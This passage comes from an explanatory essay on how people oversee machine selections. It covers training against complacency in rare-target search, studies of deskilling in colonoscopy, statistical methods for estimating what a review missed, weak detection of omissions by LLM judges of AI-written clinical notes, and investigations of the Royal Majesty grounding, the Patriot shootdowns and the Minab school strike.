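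Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe inserted test mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work, where few cases have cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test images, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer.

The most promising remedy is a short burst of frequent targets with immediate feedback. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that such bursts helped people find more targets in later searches where targets were rare, while several other attempts to change people's caution had failed. In 2013 Wolfe's group tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags. Threats were rare in the first and last sets of bags, but in the middle set half the bags held a threat and screeners got feedback on every answer. The screeners found more of the rare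 threats after the burst than before. They also became readier to report a threat, which would mean more needless bag searches. Both sets of results cover only the period shortly after the burst, so a team would have to test how soon to repeat it.

### Threat images at airports

Airport screeners practise on the job. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener reports the threat or lets it through, the software immediately shows that it was a test and whether the screener caught it. The real bag still needs a proper check, because the fake threat may have distracted the screener.

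This feedback is valuable because a screener who misses a real weapon usually never finds out. Showing that the practice helps screeners find real bombs is much harder, because almost no passenger carries one. Threats also remain rare even with the inserted images. If one bag in 50 contains a fake threat, the rate is 2%, and even at 10%, people in the 2005 experiment missed more than twice as many targets as at 50%. Occasional test images therefore probably can't replace concentrated practice.

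Screeners can also learn to recognise the tests. If the library is small, images recur, and screeners come to know a particular pistol at a particular angle. The software may place an object where it could not physically fit, or leave an edge that looks pasted in. Screeners also tell each other about the test images. A screener's score can then rise without the screener getting better at finding weapons. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger recommended in 2005 that libraries contain many threat items representative of what screeners must find, and that managers pool results over enough images before judging anyone. A simple check is to compare scores on old images with scores on new ones.

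The mix of images also matters. In 2010 Hayward Godwin and colleagues had people search X-ray images for two kinds of threat, and they were worse at finding whichever kind was rarer. A sonar team that practises mainly on fishing boats should therefore not expect to get better at finding the drifting yacht. If test contacts come from the tracker's past selections, they will leave out the vessels the officer most needs to practise on.

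### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Practice matters most if people lose their skill when a machine helps them. The best-known evidence on this comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was used. The study compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

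Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Inexperience can't explain it, because each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

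Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They saw 795 patients in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those examined with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop, but the study could not adjust for everything that brought these patients in. It also has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

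The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell furthest. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern, because a more ordinary period is likely to follow an unusually good three months. The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also less than the 28.4% before AI, although this difference could be chance. If doctors had only come to rely on the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before without it. A change in patients would lower the detection rate both with and without AI.

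### Studies that found no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

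| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients, neither group showed a clear gain or loss of skill afterwards. A small loss is still possible, but one as large as the Polish study's seems unlikely, although the two studies used different measures, which limits the comparison. One weakness of the trial is that it lasted more than three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss. Another is that three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and may never have relied on it.

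Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish drop might therefore be temporary. In terms of the three aims, the doctors may have relaxed their habit of searching while keeping the skill. A review team that keeps its tool but occasionally has to work without it is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

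A Japanese study complicates this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues spent three years following a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, yet their unaided detection rate did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates improved.

Henry and East dispute how reassuring this is in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). They note that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI, and suggest that the software's marks draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. Okumura's team gives the counts in its 2026 *Reply to Henry and East* as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. The team replies that these cancers averaged two centimetres across,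 so doctors would hardly need software to see them, and that the groups of patients probably differed. A difference between the groups seems the likelier explanation, but the risk of attentional narrowing is real enough to warrant a randomised trial.

Worry about lost skill has spread well beyond colonoscopy. In June 2026 the Annals of Internal Medicine published *The Deskilling Effect*, an article on whether AI is eroding clinical competence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review published in October, cites only the Polish study as evidence of lost skill in doctors and treats it as a signal that needs confirming. That is fair for a single before-and-after study, and the Norwegian and Japanese results give further reason for caution.

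Relying on automation for years may harm skills more than relying on it for three months. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, so the risk is not limited to recent technology.

### Learning the job with the tool switched on

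New reviewers may never acquire the skills that experienced reviewers are trying to keep. Scientific American also reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the task afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The group with the assistant did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is what a reviewer does. The trial measured what people learned from one task, so it doesn't show whether they would lose skills they already had.

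In colonoscopy, by contrast, AI may help trainees learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later, independent work of six doctors who had trained with or without AI. Those who had trained with it had better quality measures, though six doctors is a very small sample. The results may differ because a mark that shows a trainee an overlooked polyp gives immediate feedback, while an assistant that writes the code can spare the learner the work altogether.

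凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a Guardian article by medical student Simar Bajaj and surgeon Joseph Sakran. They want trainees to work through some cases without AI, much as the US aviation regulator advises pilots to fly by hand regularly. A good compromise for a review team would be to have trainees commit to their own answer before using the machine's output to find what they missed.

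### A plan for one sonar team

Suppose eight operators share a tracker that marks likely vessels and leaves the raw echoes on the display. Their plan might look like this:

| When | Content | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| First day, and after every software update | Two hours with recordings of vessels the tracker omitted or mislabelled; operators predict its mistakes before seeing them | Knowing how it fails |
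| First week, then every three months | Two simulator sessions with unannounced omissions, wrong labels and a dead microphone; answers afterwards | Habit of checking |
| Every watch | Ten minutes of manual work on one sector, at a quiet time and with a minute's warning | Habit of checking |
| Every week | Fifteen minutes of short recordings, half of them containing a vessel, with immediate answers | Finding rare vessels |
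| Every month | One hour in the simulator without the tracker, including one sudden breakdown under heavy traffic | Unaided skill |

The experiments support the kinds of practice in this table but not the exact intervals, which are a starting point. The team should lengthen an interval if scores stay steady and shorten it if they fall.

To find out whether the plan works, the team tests everyone before it starts and again three months later, at least a week after the last practice session. Each test gives every operator ten vessels that the tracker omits, 80 in total, mixed with ordinary traffic in recordings nobody has heard. If the operators find 40 the first time and 56 the second, their score has risen from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 percentage points, give or take roughly 15. A rise to 60% could easily be chance. The true margin is somewhat wider, because one weak operator can account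 for many of the misses. Starting the plan three months later for half the team, but testing everyone at the same times, would help show whether the training caused the rise.

The team should also count false reports, since operators who report every faint echo as a vessel will find more of the omitted vessels too. Scores without the tracker should not fall below their starting level. If operators improve on the weekly recordings but not on the new ones, they have learned the recordings, and the team should expand the library before adding more practice.

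## Estimating how many relevant items were left out

Trainers know how many vessels an operator missed in a test because they chose the recordings. In real work, nobody has a list of all the relevant items, so a team has to estimate how many its review left out. The estimate must include the items the machine missed as well as those the reviewers missed.

### Joint recall

A review can find a relevant item in two ways. Either the machine selects it and the reviewer keeps it, or the machine omits it and the reviewer finds it anyway. Let *r* be the machine's recall, *h* the share of relevant selected items that the reviewer keeps, and *u* the share of omitted items that the reviewer finds unaided. The recall of the whole review is then

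*R* = *rh* + (1 − *r*)*u*

In the invented collection of 10,000 items, the machine selected 90 of the 100 relevant ones, so *r* is 0.90. Suppose the reviewer keeps 95% of those, and would have found 80% of all relevant items by working without the machine:

| Arrangement | Found among the 90 selected | Found among the 10 omitted | Joint recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected items hidden (*u* = 0) | 85.5 | 0 | 85.5% |
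| Unselected items visible, half the omitted ones found (*u* = 0.5) | 85.5 | 5 | 90.5% |
| Reviewer without the machine | – | – | 80% |

The machine helps in both cases, but only slightly when the unselected items are hidden. That advantage would disappear if the machine's recall fell to 84%, because 95% of 84% is about 80%, which the reviewer finds without the machine. The reviewer's rate when working alone is not a safe estimate of *u*, because the items the machine omits may be harder than average and its marks draw attention away from them.

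By the same formula, raising *h* by one percentage point in this example raises joint recall by 0.9 points, while raising *u* by one point raises it by only 0.1. A team should usually start by reducing the number of relevant items its reviewers wrongly reject, unless the omitted items are the dangerous ones.

Confusing *r* with *R* can make the wrong tool look better. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that Relativity's generative AI tool had found 88% of the relevant documents in a set of 45,004 from the opioid litigation, while the company's older machine-learning tool had found 64%. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data. The 88% covered everything the generative tool selected. The 64% covered only documents that the older tool selected and junior lawyers then kept. Like-for-like figures reverse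 the ranking:

| Recall | Machine's selections | Selections the lawyers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Generative tool | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older tool | 97% | 64% |

The older tool reached 97% after the lawyers had read 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the set. Cormack and Grossman also have an interest in promoting their own rival method, but the table does not depend on it. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that a senior expert considered relevant, so *h* was about 0.66, and 0.97 × 0.66 gives the reported 64%. By the expert's standard, the lawyers lost far more relevant documents than the software did.

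Overall recall also depends on any culling done before the software runs. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) gives the example of a keyword search with 70% recall, software with 80% and manual review with 75%. Together they find 70% × 80% × 75%, or 42%, of the relevant documents. A firm that reports only the software's 80% therefore leaves out that the whole process misses more than half of them. This calculation requires each stage's recall to be measured on the relevant documents that reach it.

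### Sampling what the machine did not select

Someone has to look at the unselected items to estimate *r*, because checking the selected ones can't reveal it. In legal work this is called an elusion test. The team finalizes the selection, draws a random sample of the unselected documents, has someone read the sample, and counts the relevant documents in it.

Suppose the team samples 300 of the 9,000 unselected documents and finds nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the unselected documents is relevant, the chance that *n* random ones contain none is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. That value is close to 3/*n*. For a sample of 300, the bound is about 1%, or 90 relevant documents among the 9,000. If the machine selected 90 relevant documents and omitted another 90, its recall was 50%.

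The true number in the example is 10, and a clean sample is then the most likely result. It happens about 71% of the time. A lawyer who reports "we checked 300 and found nothing" has therefore ruled out a disaster but little else. A sample of 3,000 adds a great deal:

| Documents sampled | Chance of finding none if 10 were omitted | Upper bound if none is found | Lowest recall consistent with that |
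|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 71% | About 90 omitted | 50% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 7 omitted | 93% |

The bound of 7 accounts for the sample being a third of all unselected documents. But if 10 relevant documents were omitted, a sample of 3,000 would typically contain about three of them. Finding three would suggest nine omitted in all, with an upper bound of 20, so the machine's recall would be about 91% and probably at least 82%. At a minute per document, the larger sample takes 50 hours instead of five. The team would then have read 4,000 of its 10,000 documents, losing much of the time the machine was meant to save.

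Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, under any sampling plan, auditors can rule out *m* omitted items only by reading a number of unselected items roughly proportional to the total number of unselected items divided by *m*. This holds even if the auditors also read everything the machine selected and use what they have read so far to choose each next document.

They also insist that the team finalize the selection before looking at the sample. If the sample turns up two relevant emails and the team adjusts the software to catch emails like them, the old sample is no longer a reliable test of the new selection, and the team has to draw a fresh one. Comparing several cutoffs also takes larger samples. A sample of 299 documents with no relevant ones gives a 1% bound for one cutoff, but a team that wants bounds for ten cutoffs, with a 5% risk of any being wrong, needs 528 documents with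 no relevant ones for each. If the team sets its target in advance, it can instead test the cutoffs in order, from the widest selection to the narrowest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use a sample of 299.

Lawyers often choose a sample size by habit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give an elusion rate with a margin of error of two percentage points. For 9,000 documents, that margin is 180 documents, more than all the relevant documents in the example. The actual uncertainty is much smaller when almost nothing in the sample is relevant, but the number of documents it represents depends on the size of the collection. If a sample of 2,399 contains no relevant documents, up to about ten could still have been omitted among 9,000, or more than 1,100 among 900,000.

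Sampling the whole collection instead gives a direct estimate of recall, but the estimate is based only on the relevant documents in the sample. In the Redgrave case, the expert judged 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant. For the recall estimates of 88% and 64%, the true figures could therefore be from 78% to 94% and from 52% to 75%, respectively. If only 1% of a collection were relevant, a random sample of 1,000 documents would contain about ten relevant ones. If the machine had selected nine of those, its recall could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

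An elusion test of the unselected documents estimates only how many relevant documents the machine missed. Estimating the joint recall of the machine and the reviewers also requires sampling the selected documents that reviewers rejected.

### Who judges the sample

These calculations assume that the reader recognises every relevant document in the sample. If the reader spots only 80%, the bound of 90 omitted documents rises to roughly 110. Readers who know the machine's decisions may spot even fewer. Grossman and Cormack compare them to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the answer. They say that without blind judging there is no limit to how wrong an estimate can be. The team can make the judging blind with little extra effort by mixing unselected documents with selected ones and hiding the earlier decisions.

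*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, used a language model to screen titles and abstracts. An engineer who couldn't see the model's decisions then judged a random sample of 322 records. The model had excluded 2 of the 53 records that the engineer included, or 3.8%. That is encouraging, but with only 53 relevant records, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 13%.

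Disagreement about relevance also limits how high any review can score. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both judges call relevant divided by the number that at least one does. In earlier studies, the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 16% to 35%. When one archivist judged the same documents twice, at different times, the overlap was only 60% to 81%. In the 2021 article, Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert read a whole collection and a second judged the result, the first would score about 65% on both recall and precision. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75%. A court that requires 85%, measured against an independent expert, may therefore be setting a standard that careful people can't meet.

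They conclude that recall is useful for comparing methods under controlled conditions but is a poor guide to when a particular review can stop. In their view, samples of the usual size can expose a major failure but can't guarantee success. They are right that such samples can't guarantee success, but a team most needs to know about major failures. The method's record in published tests won't show, for example, that someone loaded half the files in an unreadable format.

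### Seeded items

A seeded item is a test item with a known answer, placed in the workload to see whether it is caught. Airports use seeded items to give screeners practice, but these items can also supply the missing terms of the formula. What they measure depends on where the team puts them. To measure *h*, the team plants relevant items among the machine's selections. To measure *u*, it takes items the machine has missed and plants them on a display that still shows unselected contacts. Items added to the collection before the machine runs test the whole process, because the machine can miss them too.

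If reviewers catch 16 of 20 seeded items, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 94%, which is too wide to distinguish a weak team from an excellent one. With 160 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%, but 200 planted contacts would be a heavy burden on a sonar watch. A team can spread them over several months if the tool and the staff stay much the same.

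Seeds give a misleading estimate when they don't resemble the items the review misses. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of plain items and 35% of faint ones. A manager picks 20 seeds from the files of past successes, and 15 of them are plain. On average, reviewers catch 16 of the 20, or 80%. If only a quarter of the relevant items in real work are plain, the same reviewers catch 50% of them. The best seeds are therefore real items that an earlier check found among the unselected ones. A new team has few of these, and they provide no evidence about kinds of item that nobody has ever found.

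The seeds make relevant items less rare, which helps reviewers find the real ones, so a score from a heavily seeded week may not hold for a normal one. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds, as with airport threat images. The team has to remove every seed before it hands documents to the other side or reports a contact.

### Comparing two reviewers

If two people search the same items separately, the overlap between their finds gives an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count fish by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 relevant items and the other finds 50, with 40 in common. The second reviewer found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If two-thirds is also the second reviewer's recall for relevant items in general, then 50 is two-thirds of the total:

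60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together they found 70, so about five are still missing. The method doesn't require an answer key, but both people have to search everything, including the items the machine didn't select, so it suits a few hundred items much better than 10,000.

The estimate also assumes that an item one reviewer misses is no harder than usual for the other to find, which is seldom true. Suppose there are 100 relevant items, and 25 are in a language that neither reviewer reads. The first reviewer would still find 60 items and the second 50, with 40 in common, and the estimate would still be 75. The first reviewer's recall would appear to be 80% when it was 60%.

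The estimate can be too low even when reviewers find some of the hard items. Suppose half of the 100 items are easy and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer finds 30%. On average, each reviewer finds 60 items, and 45 of those are the same, so the estimated total is 80. Together the reviewers have found 75, so the team believes that five items remain when 25 do.

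Using the machine as one of the two reviewers doesn't solve this, particularly if it was trained on the other reviewer's decisions. Adding more searches helps only if they miss different items. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), all four screening workflows excluded 209 of about 1,130 records, so nobody retrieved the full texts. A later run with another model, GPT-5.4, kept 13 of the 209. Eleven were clearly irrelevant, but two deserved a full reading, and any recall figure based on the retrieved papers would not have counted them.

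The estimate can also be too high. If two reviewers disagree about what counts as relevant, their lists overlap less, which raises the estimate of undiscovered items. In the example the overlap is 40 of 70, or 57%, well above the 16% to 35% that Cormack and Grossman quote for professional reviewers. A team should settle the disputed items before calculating the estimate. Splitting the work by speciality also inflates the estimate, because each reviewer then finds items the other doesn't look for.

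*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a related method from population counting to decide when a document review can stop. Chao's estimator is based on how many items were found only once and how many were found twice. If many were found only once, many more probably haven't been found. In simulations, a cautious version that used the upper end of the estimate reached about the same recall as earlier stopping rules with less reading. The estimator still can't count documents that every search is bound to miss.

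### Omissions in AI-written summaries

All these methods need a list of items to sample, seed or search twice. Unlike a closed document collection, an AI-written summary has no list of unselected items, because nobody divided the source into items before the model wrote the summary. Williams notes that existing studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail but not how likely a lawyer is to notice, so *u* is also unknown.

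The problem is pressing in medicine, where AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three scribes already in use, found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The largest group of failures involved missing or wrongly recorded allergies and medicines. The share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%, depending on how strict the auditors made the check.

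Many companies check such notes with an AI judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues tested whether these judges notice omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one that either lacked one fact (298 pairs) or contained an added or altered fact (202 pairs).

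Across eight simple designs, the judges scored a note with added or altered content below its correct twin 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions the figure was 50% to 63%, where a coin flip would give 50%. In practice there is no twin to compare with, and the judge must decide about a single note:

| Judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
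| Best simple judge, scoring from 0 to 10 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Simple judge giving a yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Separate steps: list the transcript's facts, then check each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long prompt with the same instruction | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement made the simple judges stricter or more lenient, but not much better at telling the notes apart. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the lack of text to examine when an allergy is missing. A summary has no list of the items it should contain. Listing the facts first in effect creates one, turning "is anything missing?" into a series of questions such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

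Average coverage of the listed facts has the same problem as a low elusion rate, because one missing fact barely changes it, however dangerous the omission. The step-by-step method listed about 38 facts per consultation. Complete notes covered 95.3% of them on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. Flagging any note that lacked a fact graded critical worked better. On one set of notes, this rule caught 20.6% of the omissions, compared with 7.6% for a cutoff on average coverage, with equally few false alarms.

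The better methods still missed most omissions. They caught almost none when the note mentioned the fact elsewhere, for example under "assessment" but not under "examination". The step-by-step method caught none of 57 such cases and the long prompt caught four. These omissions are probably the least harmful, because a doctor who reads the whole note might find the fact.

Most of the tests used one family of models and did not let them reason before answering. A simple judge from a second family flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and only 2.1% of complete notes, so better models can narrow the gap. Both families were still much better at judging what was present than what was absent.

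The study also shows that results on planted errors can be misleading. On 261 real notes from the audit, the long prompt flagged 85.1% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the auditors had found nothing. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the auditors missed. After the researchers reset the cutoff using real notes, the two rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. A clinic should therefore set its cutoff using its own notes rather than a supplier's test set.

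Clinician-written notes are not a safe answer key either. The researchers used AI to compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

In a 2025 experiment that Fox and colleagues describe, Biro and colleagues had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they caught omissions about as often as objective errors. If a draft contains 95% of what a patient needs to know, and the physician keeps all of it and restores 30% of what is missing, the final message contains 96.5%.

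Fox and colleagues suggest that the weakness for omissions may be specific to machine judges. One experiment on a different task is weak evidence for that, and the 2024 result on missed targets from Matzen and colleagues is evidence against it. The physicians in the 2025 experiment also reviewed the drafts without the source document, which makes wrong statements hard to catch as well as omissions. In a 2026 study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source found 50.4% of omissions. Giving reviewers the source is an obvious improvement, but finding half of the omissions is still a poor result when the missing item could be an allergy.

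A second model can help find omissions if it starts from the source material. In a test of 24 invented cases, Shin added a separate AI critic with an open-ended task, and it restored every dangerous finding that the first model had left out. Those cases were much simpler than a real consultation, so the critic is unlikely to restore every such finding in practice.

### Choosing a method

A team can choose a method in four steps:

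1. Decide how many omitted items, *m*, the team could accept. If one missed document would cost a few hours of extra work, the number can be large. If one missed vessel could sink the ship, it is zero.
2. Count the items that the review leaves out, *N*, and calculate 3*N*/*m*. This is roughly how many the team must sample, and find clean, to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. For 9,000 items and a limit of 90, it is 300. The shortcut overstates the number when the sample is a large part of the whole.
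3. Estimate how rare the relevant items are, from a small random sample or a similar past review. If at least one in 20 is relevant, a sample of 1,000 from the whole collection will contain about 50 and give a usable estimate of recall. If one in 1,000 is relevant, it will contain about one.
4. Compare the cost of checking with the cost of a miss. At two minutes per document, finding one relevant document in every 900 takes 30 hours, and reading on makes sense only if missing that document would cost more. At the upper bound of one in 100, finding one takes a little over three hours.

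The answers point to different methods:

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| A few hundred items | Two people search everything separately and compare their lists |
| Thousands of items, at least one in 20 relevant | A random sample of the whole collection |
| Thousands of items, relevant ones rare, some misses acceptable | A random sample of everything left out, sized by 3*N*/*m* |
| Relevant items rare, no miss acceptable | A person reads everything, with seeded items to measure what that person misses |
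| A changing picture, such as sonar | Seeded items based on real omissions, and a record of vessels that turn up later |
| AI-written summaries | A list of facts from the source, made without seeing the summary, for a random sample of summaries |

Sampling is impractical when no miss is acceptable. To be 95% sure that none of 9,000 unselected items is relevant, a team would have to read 8,550 of them and find nothing relevant, so it would make more sense to read all 9,000.

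## Investigating a review that failed

Some failures come to light without any sampling, because a ship runs aground or a missile hits the wrong building. Someone then has to find out how the machine's mistake got past the people who were supposed to catch it. The investigator should follow the item from the data to the final decision, and secure the records before a software update overwrites them:

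| Question | Records to secure |
|---|---|
| What did the machine select, and from what data? | Software version and settings, the input data with its dates, the full list of selections |
| What could the reviewer see? | A replay of the actual screen, including what was one click away |
| What contrary information existed, and where? | Other databases, colleagues' notes, public sources |
| How long did the reviewer have? | Opening and closing times for each item, staffing, other duties |
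| Was refusing practical? | Earlier refusals and what followed them, orders, rules |

The order matters because what happened at each step limits what people could have done at the next. If the tracker filtered out a vessel, there is no point in asking why an officer overlooked it.

The last question is the easiest to skip. A reviewer may have a "reject" button but be unable to use it, for instance if every rejection needs a senior officer's signature and the next step starts before anyone signs. Past refusals are good evidence of whether reviewers can reject a selection. If reviewers approved all of the last 1,000 selections, and the machine is usually wrong about 2% of the time, they approved about 20 wrong selections.

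### Hindsight and "human error"

An investigator already knows which item was wrong, so the warning signs around it look obvious. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who knew how an event had ended rated that ending as more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

One safeguard is to count how often the same warning sign appeared on items that turned out to be fine. If 300 of 1,000 target files contained old photographs, an old photograph would not have made the failed file stand out. Another is to mix the failed item with 50 others and give them all to reviewers who don't know the case, with the original screen and time limit. If 18 of 20 reviewers approve the failed item, replacing the original reviewer will achieve very little.

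Approving a wrong selection is an error, so "human error" is nearly always a true finding, but it doesn't identify what a team should change. Blaming "the system" can be just as uninformative. If the reviewer had clear evidence, enough time and the authority to act, the investigator should say so.

### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The official inquiry by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), lists no deaths or injuries.

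The wrong position came from the satellite navigation receiver. As Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003) summarise it, the antenna had separated from its cable, and soon after departure the receiver switched to dead reckoning. Dead reckoning estimates position from heading and speed, without accounting for drift from wind and current. The autopilot followed the estimate for well over a day.

The officers checked the ship's position, but mostly against the same source. They plotted hourly positions from the satellite receiver, and the master compared those with a radar map that showed the ship within 200 metres of its track. When a radar target appeared where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should have been, the chief officer took it for the buoy, although glare kept him from seeing it. He didn't tell the master he hadn't seen it, and the master didn't ask.

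The officers had independent evidence available, including a second receiver that used radio signals from land. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, and the second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that nobody had reset the ship's depth alarm from zero to three metres on leaving Bermuda, so it stayed silent over the shoals. The officers had plenty of time and were free to steer by hand.

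The chief officer testified that he had compared the positions from the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because if the error grew steadily to 17 miles, it was already about 14 miles at 17:00. Investigators should prefer instrument records to memory where both exist.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them properly, faults in the design and procedures of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. Professional Mariner argues that this focus on automation drew attention away from basic seamanship. The criticism is partly fair, because looking for a buoy and answering a lookout are duties that predate automation. But the NTSB did cite the second officer's failure, and if it had stopped there, the receiver and the training would have been unchanged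 for the next ship.

### The Patriot shootings

On 22 March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), named eight contributory factors.

Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification rules were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending to land fitted them, so the Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The Tornado didn't answer the coded signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure that the Tornado's crew couldn't see.

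Other units had a wider picture of the airspace, but the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The battery also had not loaded the codes for an identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry considered that a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal, citing a separate report by US Central Command, says they had less than a minute and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The rules let them hold fire, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they believed a missile was aimed at them. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course enough for the software to reclassify it.

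The inquiry found that the operators were fully trained, although FlightGlobal describes them as newly trained. It also found that their training covered generic threats instead of false alarms, so more of the same training would not have helped.

On 2 April another Patriot killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White as he was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The system misclassified his jet as a ballistic missile, so tighter rules for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved him.

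### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is no final count of the dead. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168, most of them children, according to an Associated Press story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. KEYT, also citing Iranian state media, reports 168 children and 14 adults. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children.

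Public evidence that a US missile hit the school is strong. According to ProPublica, the investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. President Trump blamed Iran in March, and his administration has not directly accepted responsibility. But an official told reporters that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

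Anyone can also check that the building had become a school. Satellite images analyzed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

How the school became a target is much less certain. Nearly all the information about this comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously about an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published.

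#### What the machine selected, and from what data

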